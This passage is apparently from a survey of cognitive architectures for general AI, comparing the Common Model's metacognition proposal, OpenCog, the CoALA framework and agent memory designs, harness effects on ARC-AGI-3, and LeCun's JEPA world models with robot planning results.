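Researchers disagree about whether metacognition needs its own layer. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two approaches. The hierarchical approach, used in MIDCA and Clarion, places special modules above ordinary thought. These modules monitor its current state, its history and the rules that drive it, and can change how it works. The unified approach, which Laird and colleagues prefer, has no such modules. A system thinks about itself with the same memories and cognitive cycle that it uses to think about anything else.

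For this to work, information about the system's own thinking has to be in working memory. The proposal adds three things to the Common Model:

- Buffers that report the state of each module, for example that a memory search has failed or that a result is uncertain.
- An episodic memory, so that the system can recall what it was doing and thinking earlier.
- A way to represent hypothetical situations that keeps them distinct from the real one, so that imagining an action does not lead the system to believe it has happened.

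Laird and colleagues illustrate this with a one-armed robot that puts leftovers away. It opens the refrigerator, puts one item in, closes the door, and then opens it again for the next. An instructor tells it to do better. The robot recalls the sequence from episodic memory, finds that it keeps returning to the same situation, and learns not to close the door while items remain. It does all this with ordinary recall, reasoning and learning, without a separate supervisory layer.

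Even the three architectures behind the Common Model differ on the additions. Soar has a separate episodic memory, while ACT-R and Sigma have a single declarative memory that performs some of the same functions. Soar and Sigma both create a substate when procedural memory cannot select an action. The substate signals that something is wrong and provides a place to explore alternatives. ACT-R has no equivalent, so its programmers mark hypothetical situations by convention.

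The unified proposal is economical because any improvement in ordinary reasoning also improves self-monitoring. Its drawback is that a system cannot inspect its long-term memories directly, only what it brings into working memory. Laird and colleagues accept this limit because it is efficient and fits the neuroscientific evidence about human memory. An engineer may weigh the choice differently, because a fault in a shared working memory can disable both reasoning and monitoring, whereas a separate monitor could at least be tested and replaced. The 2025 paper gives three worked examples but does not compare the two designs experimentally. Laird and colleagues also helped to build Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, which already contain versions of the extensions they propose. The case for the unified proposal is plausible, but the dispute remains open.

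### CogPrime and OpenCog Hyperon

The Common Model covers only three architectures. *40 Years of Cognitive Architectures* (2020), by Iuliia Kotseruba and John Tsotsos, estimates that researchers had produced several hundred. It examines 84 in detail and finds more than 900 practical projects that had used them. Sukhobokov and colleagues counted half as many architectures, but included only designs aimed at AGI. The number of projects shows that the architectures are useful, but 49 of the 84 were still in active development, which is a sign of how little the designs have converged.

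Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, thought that many of these designs were compatible. With Matthew Iklé and Jared Wigmore, he combined several in *The Architecture of Human-Like General Intelligence* (2012). They took the overall layout from the philosopher Aaron Sloman, the account of working memory from Stan Franklin's architecture LIDA, and the account of motivation from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's theory Psi. For long-term memory and reasoning, they used Goertzel's own design, CogPrime. They thought each source had worked out a different part of the mind in the most detail, so together the sources might cover all of it.

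A combined diagram does not specify what passes between the boxes. CogPrime uses a shared store called the Atomspace, a large network of linked items. Each item has numbers for how likely it is to be true and how much attention it deserves. Several different programs work on this store at once, including one that reasons with probabilities, one that evolves small programs by trial and error, and one that distributes attention among the items. Goertzel's central hypothesis, "cognitive synergy", is that when one method gets stuck, others can help. For example, if logical reasoning about the cup becomes too slow, a pattern-finding program might suggest which possibilities to try first. Soar responds to an impasse by running the same mechanism again on a smaller problem, whereas CogPrime would call on a different mechanism.

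The shared store makes it easy to add a component, but by Simon's argument it is also the kind of strong link to avoid. Cognitive synergy makes it even harder to test components separately. Goertzel has argued that a system missing some of its parts may perform far worse than the number missing would suggest. If he is right, poor results from an incomplete system are weak evidence about the complete one, which removes the usual way to find out early whether a design is any good. OpenCog, the open-source software for CogPrime, controlled virtual animals in game worlds, among other applications. These showed that the components could share a memory and produce behaviour together, but they were far from the general intelligence that the components were combined to achieve.

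Its successor, OpenCog Hyperon, keeps the same basic ideas but is mostly a redesign from the ground up, according to a 2023 overview by Goertzel and his colleagues. The new version of the Atomspace can spread across many computers, and a new programming language, MeTTa, lets programs inspect and rewrite other programs, including themselves. Developers can also connect neural networks to Hyperon. In 2024 SingularityNET, the organisation Goertzel leads, announced an alpha release that developers could build with. The main technical task at that stage was to make the Atomspace and MeTTa fast enough for large experiments. The designs for a mind that would run on top are still research proposals, so cognitive synergy at scale remains a hypothesis.

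Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, complain that four decades of work on cognitive architectures have become "effectively invisible" to the research that now drives AGI development. They blame this on the work not having been translated into the terms of current systems, though they acknowledge exceptions such as CoALA, a framework that gives language agents memories and a decision cycle like those of cognitive architectures. A less flattering explanation is that networks trained on large amounts of data overtook systems with hand-designed structure and rules. Soar's recent use of LLMs at an impasse fits both explanations, since the LLM supplies knowledge that Soar never had and gains a memory and decision cycle that it does not have on its own.

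## How are designs built around a language model layered?

A language model stores nothing between calls, so a program that sends it a follow-up question has to send the earlier exchange again. Much of the design work in an LLM agent therefore goes into deciding what to store, what to put into each prompt and what to do with the output. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a framework called CoALA, which provided terms for these decisions, many of them borrowed from Soar.

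### CoALA

CoALA starts from an analogy between LLMs and production systems, which are sets of if-then rules like Soar's. In the oldest production systems, a rule rewrites one string of symbols as another. If *X* is a prompt and *Y* is a continuation, an LLM applies the rule

*X* → *X Y*

except that it picks the continuation at random from many candidates *Y<sub>i</sub>*, each with probability *P*(*Y<sub>i</sub>* | *X*). Training sets these probabilities, so nobody has to write the rules by hand, but nobody can read them off the network either. A designer can still influence which rule fires by changing *X*. For example, a program may add a retrieved document *O* to a question *Q* before the model produces an answer *A*, which gives the sequence *Q* → *Q O* → *Q O A*. In Soar, a fixed control procedure chooses between rules. In an LLM agent, the code that writes the prompts does part of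 that job.

The framework describes an agent by its memory, its possible actions and its way of choosing between them. It has four kinds of memory, with the same names as Soar's. Episodic memory again contains past experiences, and semantic memory contains facts, including facts about the agent itself. The other two take a different form in an LLM agent:

- Working memory contains what the agent is using now, such as the latest input, its goals and anything it has just retrieved or worked out. It persists between calls, and the harness builds each prompt from part of it.
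- Procedural memory contains the agent's ways of doing things, partly in the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) and partly in the agent's code.

Episodic and semantic memory can start empty, but a designer has to supply the procedural memory. Sumers and colleagues consider letting an agent write to procedural memory much riskier than letting it write to the other two, because the changes could introduce bugs or undermine its designers' intentions.

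External actions affect something outside the agent, such as a robot arm, a person in conversation or a website. Internal actions work on memory. Retrieval copies something from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning uses the LLM to turn the contents of working memory into new contents, and learning writes to long-term memory.

The agent chooses actions in a repeating cycle. It proposes one or more candidates, evaluates them, selects one and executes it, then starts again with what it observes. It can retrieve information and reason as often as it needs to while planning. If no candidate is good enough, it proposes more.

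Sumers and colleagues used these terms to compare five well-known agents:

| Agent | Where it acts | Long-term memory it writes to | Internal actions | Planning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | A kitchen, through a robot | None | None | Evaluates 551 fixed skills |
| ReAct | Websites, Wikipedia and text games | None | Reasoning | Proposes |
| Voyager | The game Minecraft | Procedural (a library of code) | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | Proposes |
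| Generative Agents | A simulated world with other agents | Episodic and semantic | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | Proposes |
| Tree of Thoughts | Puzzles and writing tasks | None | Reasoning | Proposes, evaluates, selects |

Only Tree of Thoughts went through all three planning steps, and it had no long-term memory to write to. None of the five had every part of the framework, so CoALA was useful for describing existing designs and finding gaps, but it did not summarise a proven design. It also concentrates on a single agent. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) criticises it for leaving open how people should oversee an agent and how several agents should work together.

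### One request through an agent

Sumers and colleagues sketch a shopping assistant to show how a designer would use CoALA. Suppose a customer asks it for the same running shoes as last year, but waterproof and by Friday. A typical agent would handle the request like this:

1. The harness adds the message to working memory. It then assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the recent conversation and the new message.
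2. A small neural network turns the message into a list of numbers, and the harness looks for stored records with similar numbers. It finds last year's purchase, in size 42, and adds the record to the prompt.
3. The model produces a request for a tool, in a fixed format that gives the tool's name and its inputs. Here it requests a search for waterproof running shoes in size 42.
4. The harness reads the request, runs the search and puts the three results into working memory. The model has no direct connection to the shop's database.
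5. The harness calls the model again. The model rejects one pair because it would arrive on Monday, and writes a reply offering the other two.
6. When the conversation ends, the model writes a summary and the harness stores it in episodic memory. The next time this customer writes, step 2 can find it.

OpenAI's models produce private reasoning before they reply or request a tool, and ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex keep that reasoning in the conversation history. If the history grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary and continues. This technique is called compaction.

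The request passes through the model three times, and each output becomes input for a later step. Text is the common format for almost everything, which makes it easy to connect a new tool or database. But text can contain almost anything, so it is not a narrow interface in the way an internet packet is.

It is also unclear where the agent ends. Sumers and colleagues put the shop's catalogue in semantic memory, which would make step 4 an internal retrieval, but they later suggest that a store belongs to the agent if the agent controls it. By that test, an offline copy of Wikipedia that only the agent can edit is part of the agent, but Wikipedia itself is not, because other people can edit it. The shop's staff edit the catalogue and the assistant cannot, so the catalogue should also be outside the agent, and step 4 would be an external action.

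Engineers can test the retrieval step separately, but a system that does well on that test can still lead to wrong answers. In *Fortunate Recall*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) wrote 516 questions about fictional people whose circumstances change over 18 simulated months. They scored what each memory system retrieved and the answers that an LLM gave from it. One system, MemoryOS, passed 70.5% of the retrieval tests but led to only 13.2% correct answers, because it retrieved summaries too general to contain mistakes or to be useful. On questions about cancelled plans, MemoryOS passed 57% of the retrieval tests but led to 7.5% correct answers, while Mullick and Tüzün's own system passed 5% but led to 37.5%. LLMs did all the marking and no human checked it, so the gaps between systems are more reliable than the percentages.

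### Other ways to divide memory

Researchers divide an agent's memory in several incompatible ways, although it looks like the easiest part to standardise because every design needs some and databases are a mature technology. *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (Shan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) first classifies memory by how long information lasts. Sensory memory is the incoming prompt, short-term memory is the text the model can process at once, and long-term memory is everything in outside storage. The paper also classifies memory by its physical form, which may be text, saved intermediate calculations, the model's weights or a running internal state. A fact about a customer could move between these forms without changing its place in CoALA's scheme.

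In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) present LIGHT, a design with three parts: an episodic index of the whole conversation, a working memory of the latest exchanges, and a scratchpad of important facts that the model updates as it goes. The scratchpad mixes general facts, life events and future plans, which CoALA would separate. The researchers removed each part in turn to measure its contribution. In conversations of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the system did slightly better without working memory. At ten million tokens, removing working memory lowered performance by 5.7%. The best division may therefore depend on how long the agent has to remember things.

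### Roynard's four layers

Roynard (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents*, objects that most of these schemes ignore how long different things should last. He proposes four layers, each with its own rule for when the contents may change:

| Layer | What it contains | How long it lasts | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What is true | Indefinitely, though newer evidence can supersede it | All agents |
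| Memory | What happened | It fades unless something reinforces it | One agent |
| Wisdom | What works | Until enough evidence supports a revision | Draws on several sources |
| Intelligence | The capacity to reason | Only while the model is running | One call |

The same event can produce entries in several layers. In one of Roynard's examples, a user's preference for a dark screen belongs in Knowledge, and the fact that the user mentioned it yesterday belongs in Memory. A rule to check the user's preferences before answering questions about screen design belongs in Wisdom. A new rule in Wisdom starts as a prediction that the agent can easily drop. It becomes harder to change once three or more separate sessions have supported it.

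Roynard criticizes CoALA for naming semantic and episodic memory without giving separate rules for how each persists. It classes both a research finding and the memory of a user's complaint as "long-term memory". He is right about the omission, which Sumers and colleagues had partly acknowledged when they wrote that few researchers had studied how agents should modify or delete memories. But CoALA does not require the two kinds of memory to follow the same rule, so a designer could add Roynard's rules without abandoning the framework.

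His main example of the resulting error is NornicDB, a database for AI agents. It gives episodic memories a half-life of 7 days, semantic memories 69 days and procedural memories 693 days. If a record starts with a weight of 1 and has a half-life of *h* days, its weight after *t* days is

*w* = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

Suppose the shopping assistant stores a customer's shoe size as a semantic memory. After 138 days, two half-lives have passed and the weight is 2<sup>−2</sup>, or a quarter, even though the customer's shoe size hasn't changed. If the database multiplies each record's relevance by its weight, a shoe size with a relevance of 0.9 scores 0.225 and ranks below a fresh record with a relevance of 0.3. Roynard would leave the stored fact unchanged and let the agent favour recent records only when a question requires them. If the customer later reported a different size, the new record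 would supersede the old one, and the database would keep both and link them.

This is convincing for facts that don't expire. But many facts about people do expire, often without anyone telling the agent. If a customer gave an address six years ago, its age is a reason to doubt it even if no newer address has arrived. A falling weight can represent that doubt, although a single half-life for all semantic memories is crude. Mullick and Tüzün use different half-lives for different subjects, from 4 days for practical arrangements such as flights to 19 days for facts about a person's identity. They combine this with supersession, so the two approaches are compatible.

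Roynard calls his layers "co-equal substrates" rather than a strict hierarchy, so they would not count as a stack, which needs ordered layers. He has built Knowledge and Memory as separate programs that run without calling an LLM, which makes them easier to test than most agent memory. He spreads Wisdom across the model's weights, configuration files and stored rules. He also accepts that a designer could merge Knowledge and Wisdom. The proposal is a position paper by one independent researcher, posted as a preprint.

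### What the BEAM benchmark shows

Roynard's strongest empirical evidence comes from BEAM, the benchmark that Tavakoli and colleagues published alongside LIGHT. It contains 100 artificial conversations, each 100,000 to 10 million tokens long, with 20 questions about each. An LLM scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how many of the required points it contains. Tavakoli and colleagues tested four models in three ways: with as much of the conversation as would fit in the prompt, with a simple search over past exchanges, and with LIGHT.

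Roynard picks out three abilities. Contradiction resolution means noticing and reconciling statements that conflict, temporal reasoning covers dates and durations, and knowledge update means using the newest version of a fact. These are the lowest and highest scores across the twelve combinations of model and method:

| Ability | 100,000 tokens | 10 million tokens | Roynard's figure for 10 million |
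|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction resolution | 0.006–0.050 | 0–0.050 | below 0.05 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.100–0.275 | 0–0.075 | 0.12 |
| Knowledge update | 0.125–0.450 | 0.050–0.375 | 0.26–0.39 |

The last two of Roynard's figures do not match the scores that Tavakoli and colleagues report, though he is right that the systems did very badly on contradictions. He concludes that the main problem is how systems store information, not how well they search it. But the contradiction scores are about as low at 100,000 tokens, which all four models could take in at once. If a model cannot resolve a contradiction even when its input includes the whole conversation, better storage may not solve the problem. The models, which included GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were also small or old even for 2025. Roynard himself reports that a later system, Hindsight, scored 64.1% overall at 10 million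 tokens, while the best average in the BEAM paper at that length was 26.6%.

Roynard also ran a small experiment with 80 questions on contradictions and time from the shortest conversations. A divided version of the system, which sent each question to either the Knowledge program or the Memory program, scored 46.3%. A version that searched a single store scored 33.4%. But the divided version used the benchmark's own labels to decide where to send each question, and a real agent would not have those labels. When Roynard replaced them with a simple keyword rule, in a test on two conversations, the divided version did worse than the undivided one. So the division helps if the type of question is already known, and identifying the type may be most of the problem. Another limitation is that the same model produced and marked the answers.

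In a larger test, Mullick and Tüzün compared their system with Mem0, an existing memory system, on BEAM conversations of a million tokens. Their full system, which sorts facts into eleven categories and has rules for replacing and expiring them, resolved 29 of 70 contradictions. A version with the same rules but only one category resolved 19, and Mem0 resolved 5. Both the rules and the sorting helped resolve contradictions.

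The overall results were less favourable. Across four abilities, the full system answered 131 of 280 questions correctly, compared with 135 when Mullick and Tüzün switched off all the rules for replacing and expiring facts. Most of the loss came from knowledge updates, where the system had sometimes wrongly labelled two facts as versions of the same thing and discarded the one that was still current. Supersession, which is central to Roynard's Knowledge layer, has the same weakness, because it works only if something reliably identifies which old fact a new one replaces.

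The choice of categories mattered much less. When Mullick and Tüzün replaced their eleven categories with the familiar semantic, episodic and procedural ones and left the rest of the system unchanged, the score on their own benchmark changed by only 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. On BEAM, the benefit of adding categories levelled off at about seven. If several divisions work about equally well, designers have little reason to agree on one for the sake of performance.

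### The Unified Mind Model

Memory also has no agreed place in the larger design. *Unified Mind Model* (Hu and Ying, 2025) arranges a whole agent in four levels and takes its overall plan from global workspace theory, a psychological theory in which many specialised processes work in parallel and share information through a central workspace. A footnote dates the paper to March 2023, before CoALA, but it came out only in 2025.

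The language models are at the bottom. A Specialist module above them contains tools, perception, output and long-term memory. A Central Processing module collects relevant information into a package called a Thought, uses a language model to decide what to do next, and broadcasts the decision to the specialists. A Driver System at the top sets goals. Its monitor tracks Central Processing so that the system can change a goal if the work is going badly.

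In the shoe example, Central Processing would combine the customer's message with last year's purchase and send a decision to the search tool. The Driver System would maintain the goal of finding shoes by Friday, and might relax it if nothing could arrive in time. In CoALA, that goal is an item in working memory, and no separate component manages it.

The two designs also differ in how they classify the internet and long-term memory. Hu and Ying suggest that the internet can serve as part of an agent's long-term memory, while Sumers and colleagues class a live website as part of the outside world. Hu and Ying also put long-term memory at the same level as a web search or a calculator, while CoALA gives memory its own set of actions.

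The Unified Mind Model has a clearer order than CoALA because its tools would work without the workspace, and the workspace could pursue a fixed goal without the Driver System. But its interfaces are no narrower than CoALA's, because the modules communicate in ordinary language. Replacing the language model at the bottom would also change how everything above it behaves.

### How much is in the model and how much in the harness?

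All these designs assume that the software around a model matters. The clearest recent measurement of its effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. A system gets no instructions and must discover each game's rules and goal by playing. Its score depends on how efficiently it uses its moves compared with people who played the same games.

In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Those are the best results for each, at different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

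| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harnesses differ in what they carry from one move to the next. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. One of Astra's notes read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts the history when it gets long.

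OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained in July why this matters. With the official harness, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits when its models score higher, but ARC Prize's test of Astra supports the same conclusion.

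In CoALA's terms, the Provider Adapter improves working memory. It does not add a planner or any knowledge of the games, so the gap is not evidence that the harness solved them. Astra still had to work out the rules, and the harness determined how much of that work it could use on its next move. The human testers' conditions were closer to those of the Provider Adapter in this respect, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize still reports scores from the Standard harness because they allow a fair comparison between companies and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness.

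The model also made a large difference. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, while Sol scored 38.3% with the settings that OpenAI recommends. Sol played the public set of games and Astra a partly private one, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Better handling of the history added 25 points for Sol and between 36 and 81 for Astra, depending on the reasoning setting, so the share of the score due to the harness is not fixed.

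Press coverage often confused the two effects. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. It also notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. TNW's headline overstates the harness's role, because nobody has shown that a weaker model would score near 99.9% in the same harness. The published results also vary preserved reasoning and compaction together, so they do not show how much each contributed.

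Astra scored at least 36 points higher on this benchmark with a private format designed for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI trains to work with their earlier reasoning available, than it did with visible notes. This is awkward for anyone who wants a standard interface between a model and its memory, because visible notes are the better interface by the usual engineering criteria: people can read them, and any company's model can use them.

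How far this applies to other work is uncertain. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world, and that it does not claim Astra is AGI. Its researchers also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. These programs are part of the harness by the usual definition, but the model wrote them during the game without a designer specifying them.

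## How do designs built around a world model or reinforcement learning differ?

A world model is a component or learned representation that predicts how the world will change, including after an action. The program that GPT-6 Astra wrote to check its predictions in a maze game relied on a rough one. Some researchers would put a world model at the centre of an AGI instead of a language model. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, published the best-known plan of this kind while he was Meta's chief AI scientist.

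Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (RL), has a rival plan. In RL, an agent tries actions, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in total. In both plans, the agent uses a world model to choose actions. But LeCun wants the agent to learn mostly by watching, because trial and error in the real world is expensive and sometimes dangerous, while Sutton wants it to learn from the results of its own actions.

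### LeCun's six modules

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, divides an agent into six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensors.
- The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts future states, including those that would follow from a proposed series of actions.
- The cost module reduces a state to one number, the agent's "discomfort". It adds a fixed intrinsic cost, for things such as damage or a low battery, to the output of a trainable critic, which estimates intrinsic costs still to come.
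- The actor proposes actions and searches for a series with a low cost.
- Short-term memory stores past, current and predicted states with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, meaning the system can calculate how a small change in any of its internal numbers would change the final cost. It can then improve a plan, or the modules themselves, through many small adjustments that lower the cost.

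The configurator takes input from all the other modules and changes their parameters, so dependencies run in both directions and the modules don't form a stack. An engineer who replaced one module would have to check how the configurator controls the new one.

The agent can act in two ways. In Mode-1 it reacts: a trained network called a policy turns the current state directly into an action, without using the world model. In Mode-2 it plans:

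1. Perception estimates the current state, *s*[0].
2. The actor proposes a series of actions, *a*[0], *a*[1] and so on.
3. The world model predicts the state after each action, using *s*[*t*+1] = Pred(*s*[*t*], *a*[*t*]).
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores, *F* = *C*(*s*[1]) + … + *C*(*s*[*T*]).
5. The actor changes the actions to reduce *F*, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until the total is low.
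6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, then observes the world and starts again.

The military vehicles that Albus designed planned in a similar way, but LeCun's agent would learn its world model and critic from data. Planning in Mode-2 is slow, and the agent can plan for only one complex task at a time because it has only one world model. LeCun therefore proposes using finished plans to train the Mode-1 policy, so that a practised action no longer needs planning. Soar's chunking does much the same with rules.

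### A small planning problem

Suppose a robot stands at position 0 on a line and has to reach position 3. It has two moves, each of +1 or +2. The floor at position 2 is wet, and standing there carries a penalty of 10. Let the cost of any position be its distance from 3, plus the penalty if it applies. The world model here is simple addition, and there are only four possible plans:

| Plan | Predicted positions | Cost of each | Total |
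|---|---|---|---|
| +1, then +1 | 1, 2 | 2, 11 | 13 |
| +1, then +2 | 1, 3 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| +2, then +1 | 2, 3 | 11, 0 | 11 |
| +2, then +2 | 2, 4 | 11, 1 | 12 |

The planner chooses +1, then +2. It makes the first move, checks where the robot is, and plans again from there.

A planner that scored only the final position would rate the second and third plans equally, since both end at 3, and might send the robot across the wet floor. The robot planners that LeCun's colleagues have built also score only the end of a plan, or the next subgoal.

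### Predicting a representation

The state of a real room is much harder to predict than a position on a line. A model that predicts the next frame of a video pixel by pixel has to guess where every leaf outside the window will be, although the leaves have no bearing on the robot's task. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One encoder turns what the system has observed, *x*, into a list of numbers *s<sub>x</sub>*, and another turns what comes next, *y*, into *s<sub>y</sub>*. A predictor estimates *s<sub>y</sub>* from *s<sub>x</sub>*, and training reduces the error

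*D* = ‖Pred(*s<sub>x</sub>*, *z*) − *s<sub>y</sub>*‖

which is the distance between the predicted and the actual representation. The optional variable *z* stands for information about *y* that *x* does not contain. Changing *z* gives a different possible future.

Training on this objective alone can lead to collapse, where both encoders produce the same numbers whatever they receive, making the prediction perfect but useless. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives four criteria for avoiding this. The representations of *x* and *y* should each be as informative as possible, the representation of *y* should be predictable from that of *x*, and *z* should carry as little information as possible. One training method, VICReg, keeps the representations informative by making each number in them vary across examples and making the numbers as independent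 of one another as possible.

JEPAs can be stacked in layers, with one taking another's representations as input and predicting further ahead in less detail. In Meta AI's example of a cook making crêpes, a high-level model could predict that the cook will mix the ingredients and then fry the batter, while a low-level model could predict the path of the cook's hand for only a moment. When such a system plans, the high level's "actions" are subgoals for the level below.

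### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to real robots in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained an encoder with up to a billion adjustable numbers on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of each clip and predicting their representations. Because these videos contain no record of anyone's actions, the researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on just under 62 hours of robot-arm video in which every movement was known. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts how the representation of the scene will change after a given movement.

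The researchers give the robot a task by showing it a picture of the goal. The planner tries 800 random movements in the world model and finds the ones whose predicted results are closest to the goal's representation. It then samples new movements near those. After ten rounds the arm makes one movement, and the whole process takes 16 seconds.

The team tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model that learned to imitate robot demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%. In one of the laboratories, the team also tested a planner based on Cosmos, a video-generation model. It needed four minutes for each movement and never completed the task, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded there with the cup in 80% of trials and with the box in 50%.

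The comparison with Cosmos is good evidence that planning with representations can take much less computation than planning with generated video. It was small, with ten trials per task, and Cosmos was allowed only a tenth as many samples because it was so slow. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

A larger qualification is that people did part of the planning. For each pick-and-place trial, the researchers gave V-JEPA 2-AC three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The system worked towards each picture for a fixed number of steps, then switched to the next.

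### Two ways to add levels

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from Meta and several universities, removes the intermediate pictures. With only the final picture, the original V-JEPA 2-AC planner failed every pick-and-place trial. To move a cup across a table, the arm has to reach for it and lift it, which may temporarily make the scene look less like the goal. A planner that scores movements by how closely the resulting scene matches the goal picture tends to reject these steps.

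The method, called HWM, adds a second predictor that predicts further ahead in each step. Its actions are "macro-actions", each a list of four numbers that summarises a sequence of ordinary movements. The upper planner searches for a series of macro-actions that leads to the goal. The first state it predicts becomes the subgoal for the lower planner, which chooses the actual movements. Both levels replan after each step.

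| System | Goal it received | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, in the 2025 tests | Three pictures | 80% | 65% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | One picture | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC with HWM's upper level | One picture | 70% | 60% |
| Octo | One picture | 0% | 0% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub>-DROID | An instruction in words | 68% | 36% |

The last four rows come from the same set of tests, with 50 trials for each object. π<sub>0.5</sub>-DROID is a robot model that turns images and language into actions. Its comparison with HWM is only a rough guide, because it received its goals in a different form and the π models used about 77 times as much training data. HWM's upper level also raised success at opening and closing drawers from 30% to 70%.

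Long predictions are more accurate with two levels because errors accumulate at every step and the upper model takes fewer steps. The lower model may need 16 steps to predict two seconds ahead, while the upper model needs one. The lower model was more accurate up to about one second, and the upper model from about 1.5 seconds. The benefit grows with the length of the task. In Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, adding the second level raised success from 84% to 89% when the goal was 25 steps away, and from 17% to 61% when it was 75 steps away. Success still fell as tasks got longer, and some failures on the real robot arm may have happened because the upper level's subgoals left out details the lower level needed.

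In HWM, both levels use the same representation. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own, which is closer to LeCun's original plan. In the paper's tests on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, a single-level planner succeeded in 18% of trials. A three-level planner succeeded in 73% and used less computation. Adding a fourth level reduced success to 63%.

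The upper levels had kept the robot's position in the maze but largely discarded the position of its legs, which changes quickly and is hard to predict far ahead. This gives a better measure of progress when the goal is a place and posture does not matter. When Zhang and colleagues used this measure with an ordinary one-level planner, the success rate was at most 31%, so most of the improvement came from planning at several levels. Separate representations also helped. In AntMaze, the three-level H-JEPA succeeded almost twice as often as a three-level version of HWM.

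The advantage did not hold in every task. H-JEPA and HWM performed about equally in two of the four simulated environments, and both got worse in Push-T with three or more levels, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training examples. In the manipulation tasks, the upper levels discarded little of the fast-changing detail. On real robot video, the first version of the model failed completely because its encoder kept the easily predicted background and dropped the robot. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the model to infer which action led from one state to the next. They then compared its plans with recorded human ones, but have not yet used it to control a physical robot.

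The two designs also differ in how easily engineers can change them. HWM's upper level produces subgoals in the format that the lower level already uses. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses this to add an upper level to another model, LeWorldModel, without altering the original representation. H-JEPA trains all its levels together, and errors at the top change the encoders at the bottom, so an engineer could not expect a level from one H-JEPA to fit another.

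Planning at several levels is also slow. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) reports that H-JEPA starts with 25 to 800 candidate action sequences at each level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. The paper proposes a network that produces good candidates in one pass, from which the planner picks the best. This partly implements LeCun's idea of training Mode-1 on the results of Mode-2.

### How much of LeCun's design exists?

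The robot systems have good versions of some modules and almost nothing of others:

| Module | What the robot systems have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A video encoder | Adjustment to the task |
| World model | Predictions at one or more levels | Several possible futures after the same action |
| Cost | Distance from a goal picture or subgoal | The intrinsic cost and the critic |
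| Actor | A search over possible actions | A reactive policy trained on finished plans |
| Short-term memory | At most, recent states | A lasting record of states and their costs |
| Configurator | Nothing | The whole module |

LeCun thinks the world model must represent several possible futures, because the real world is not fully predictable. The robot systems predict one future for each series of actions. They can leave unpredictable details out of the representation, as H-JEPA does, but that won't help with an uncertain event that matters, such as whether a person will step into the robot's path. Planning for such events also takes a lot of computation, because two possible outcomes at every step lead to 1,024 futures after ten steps.

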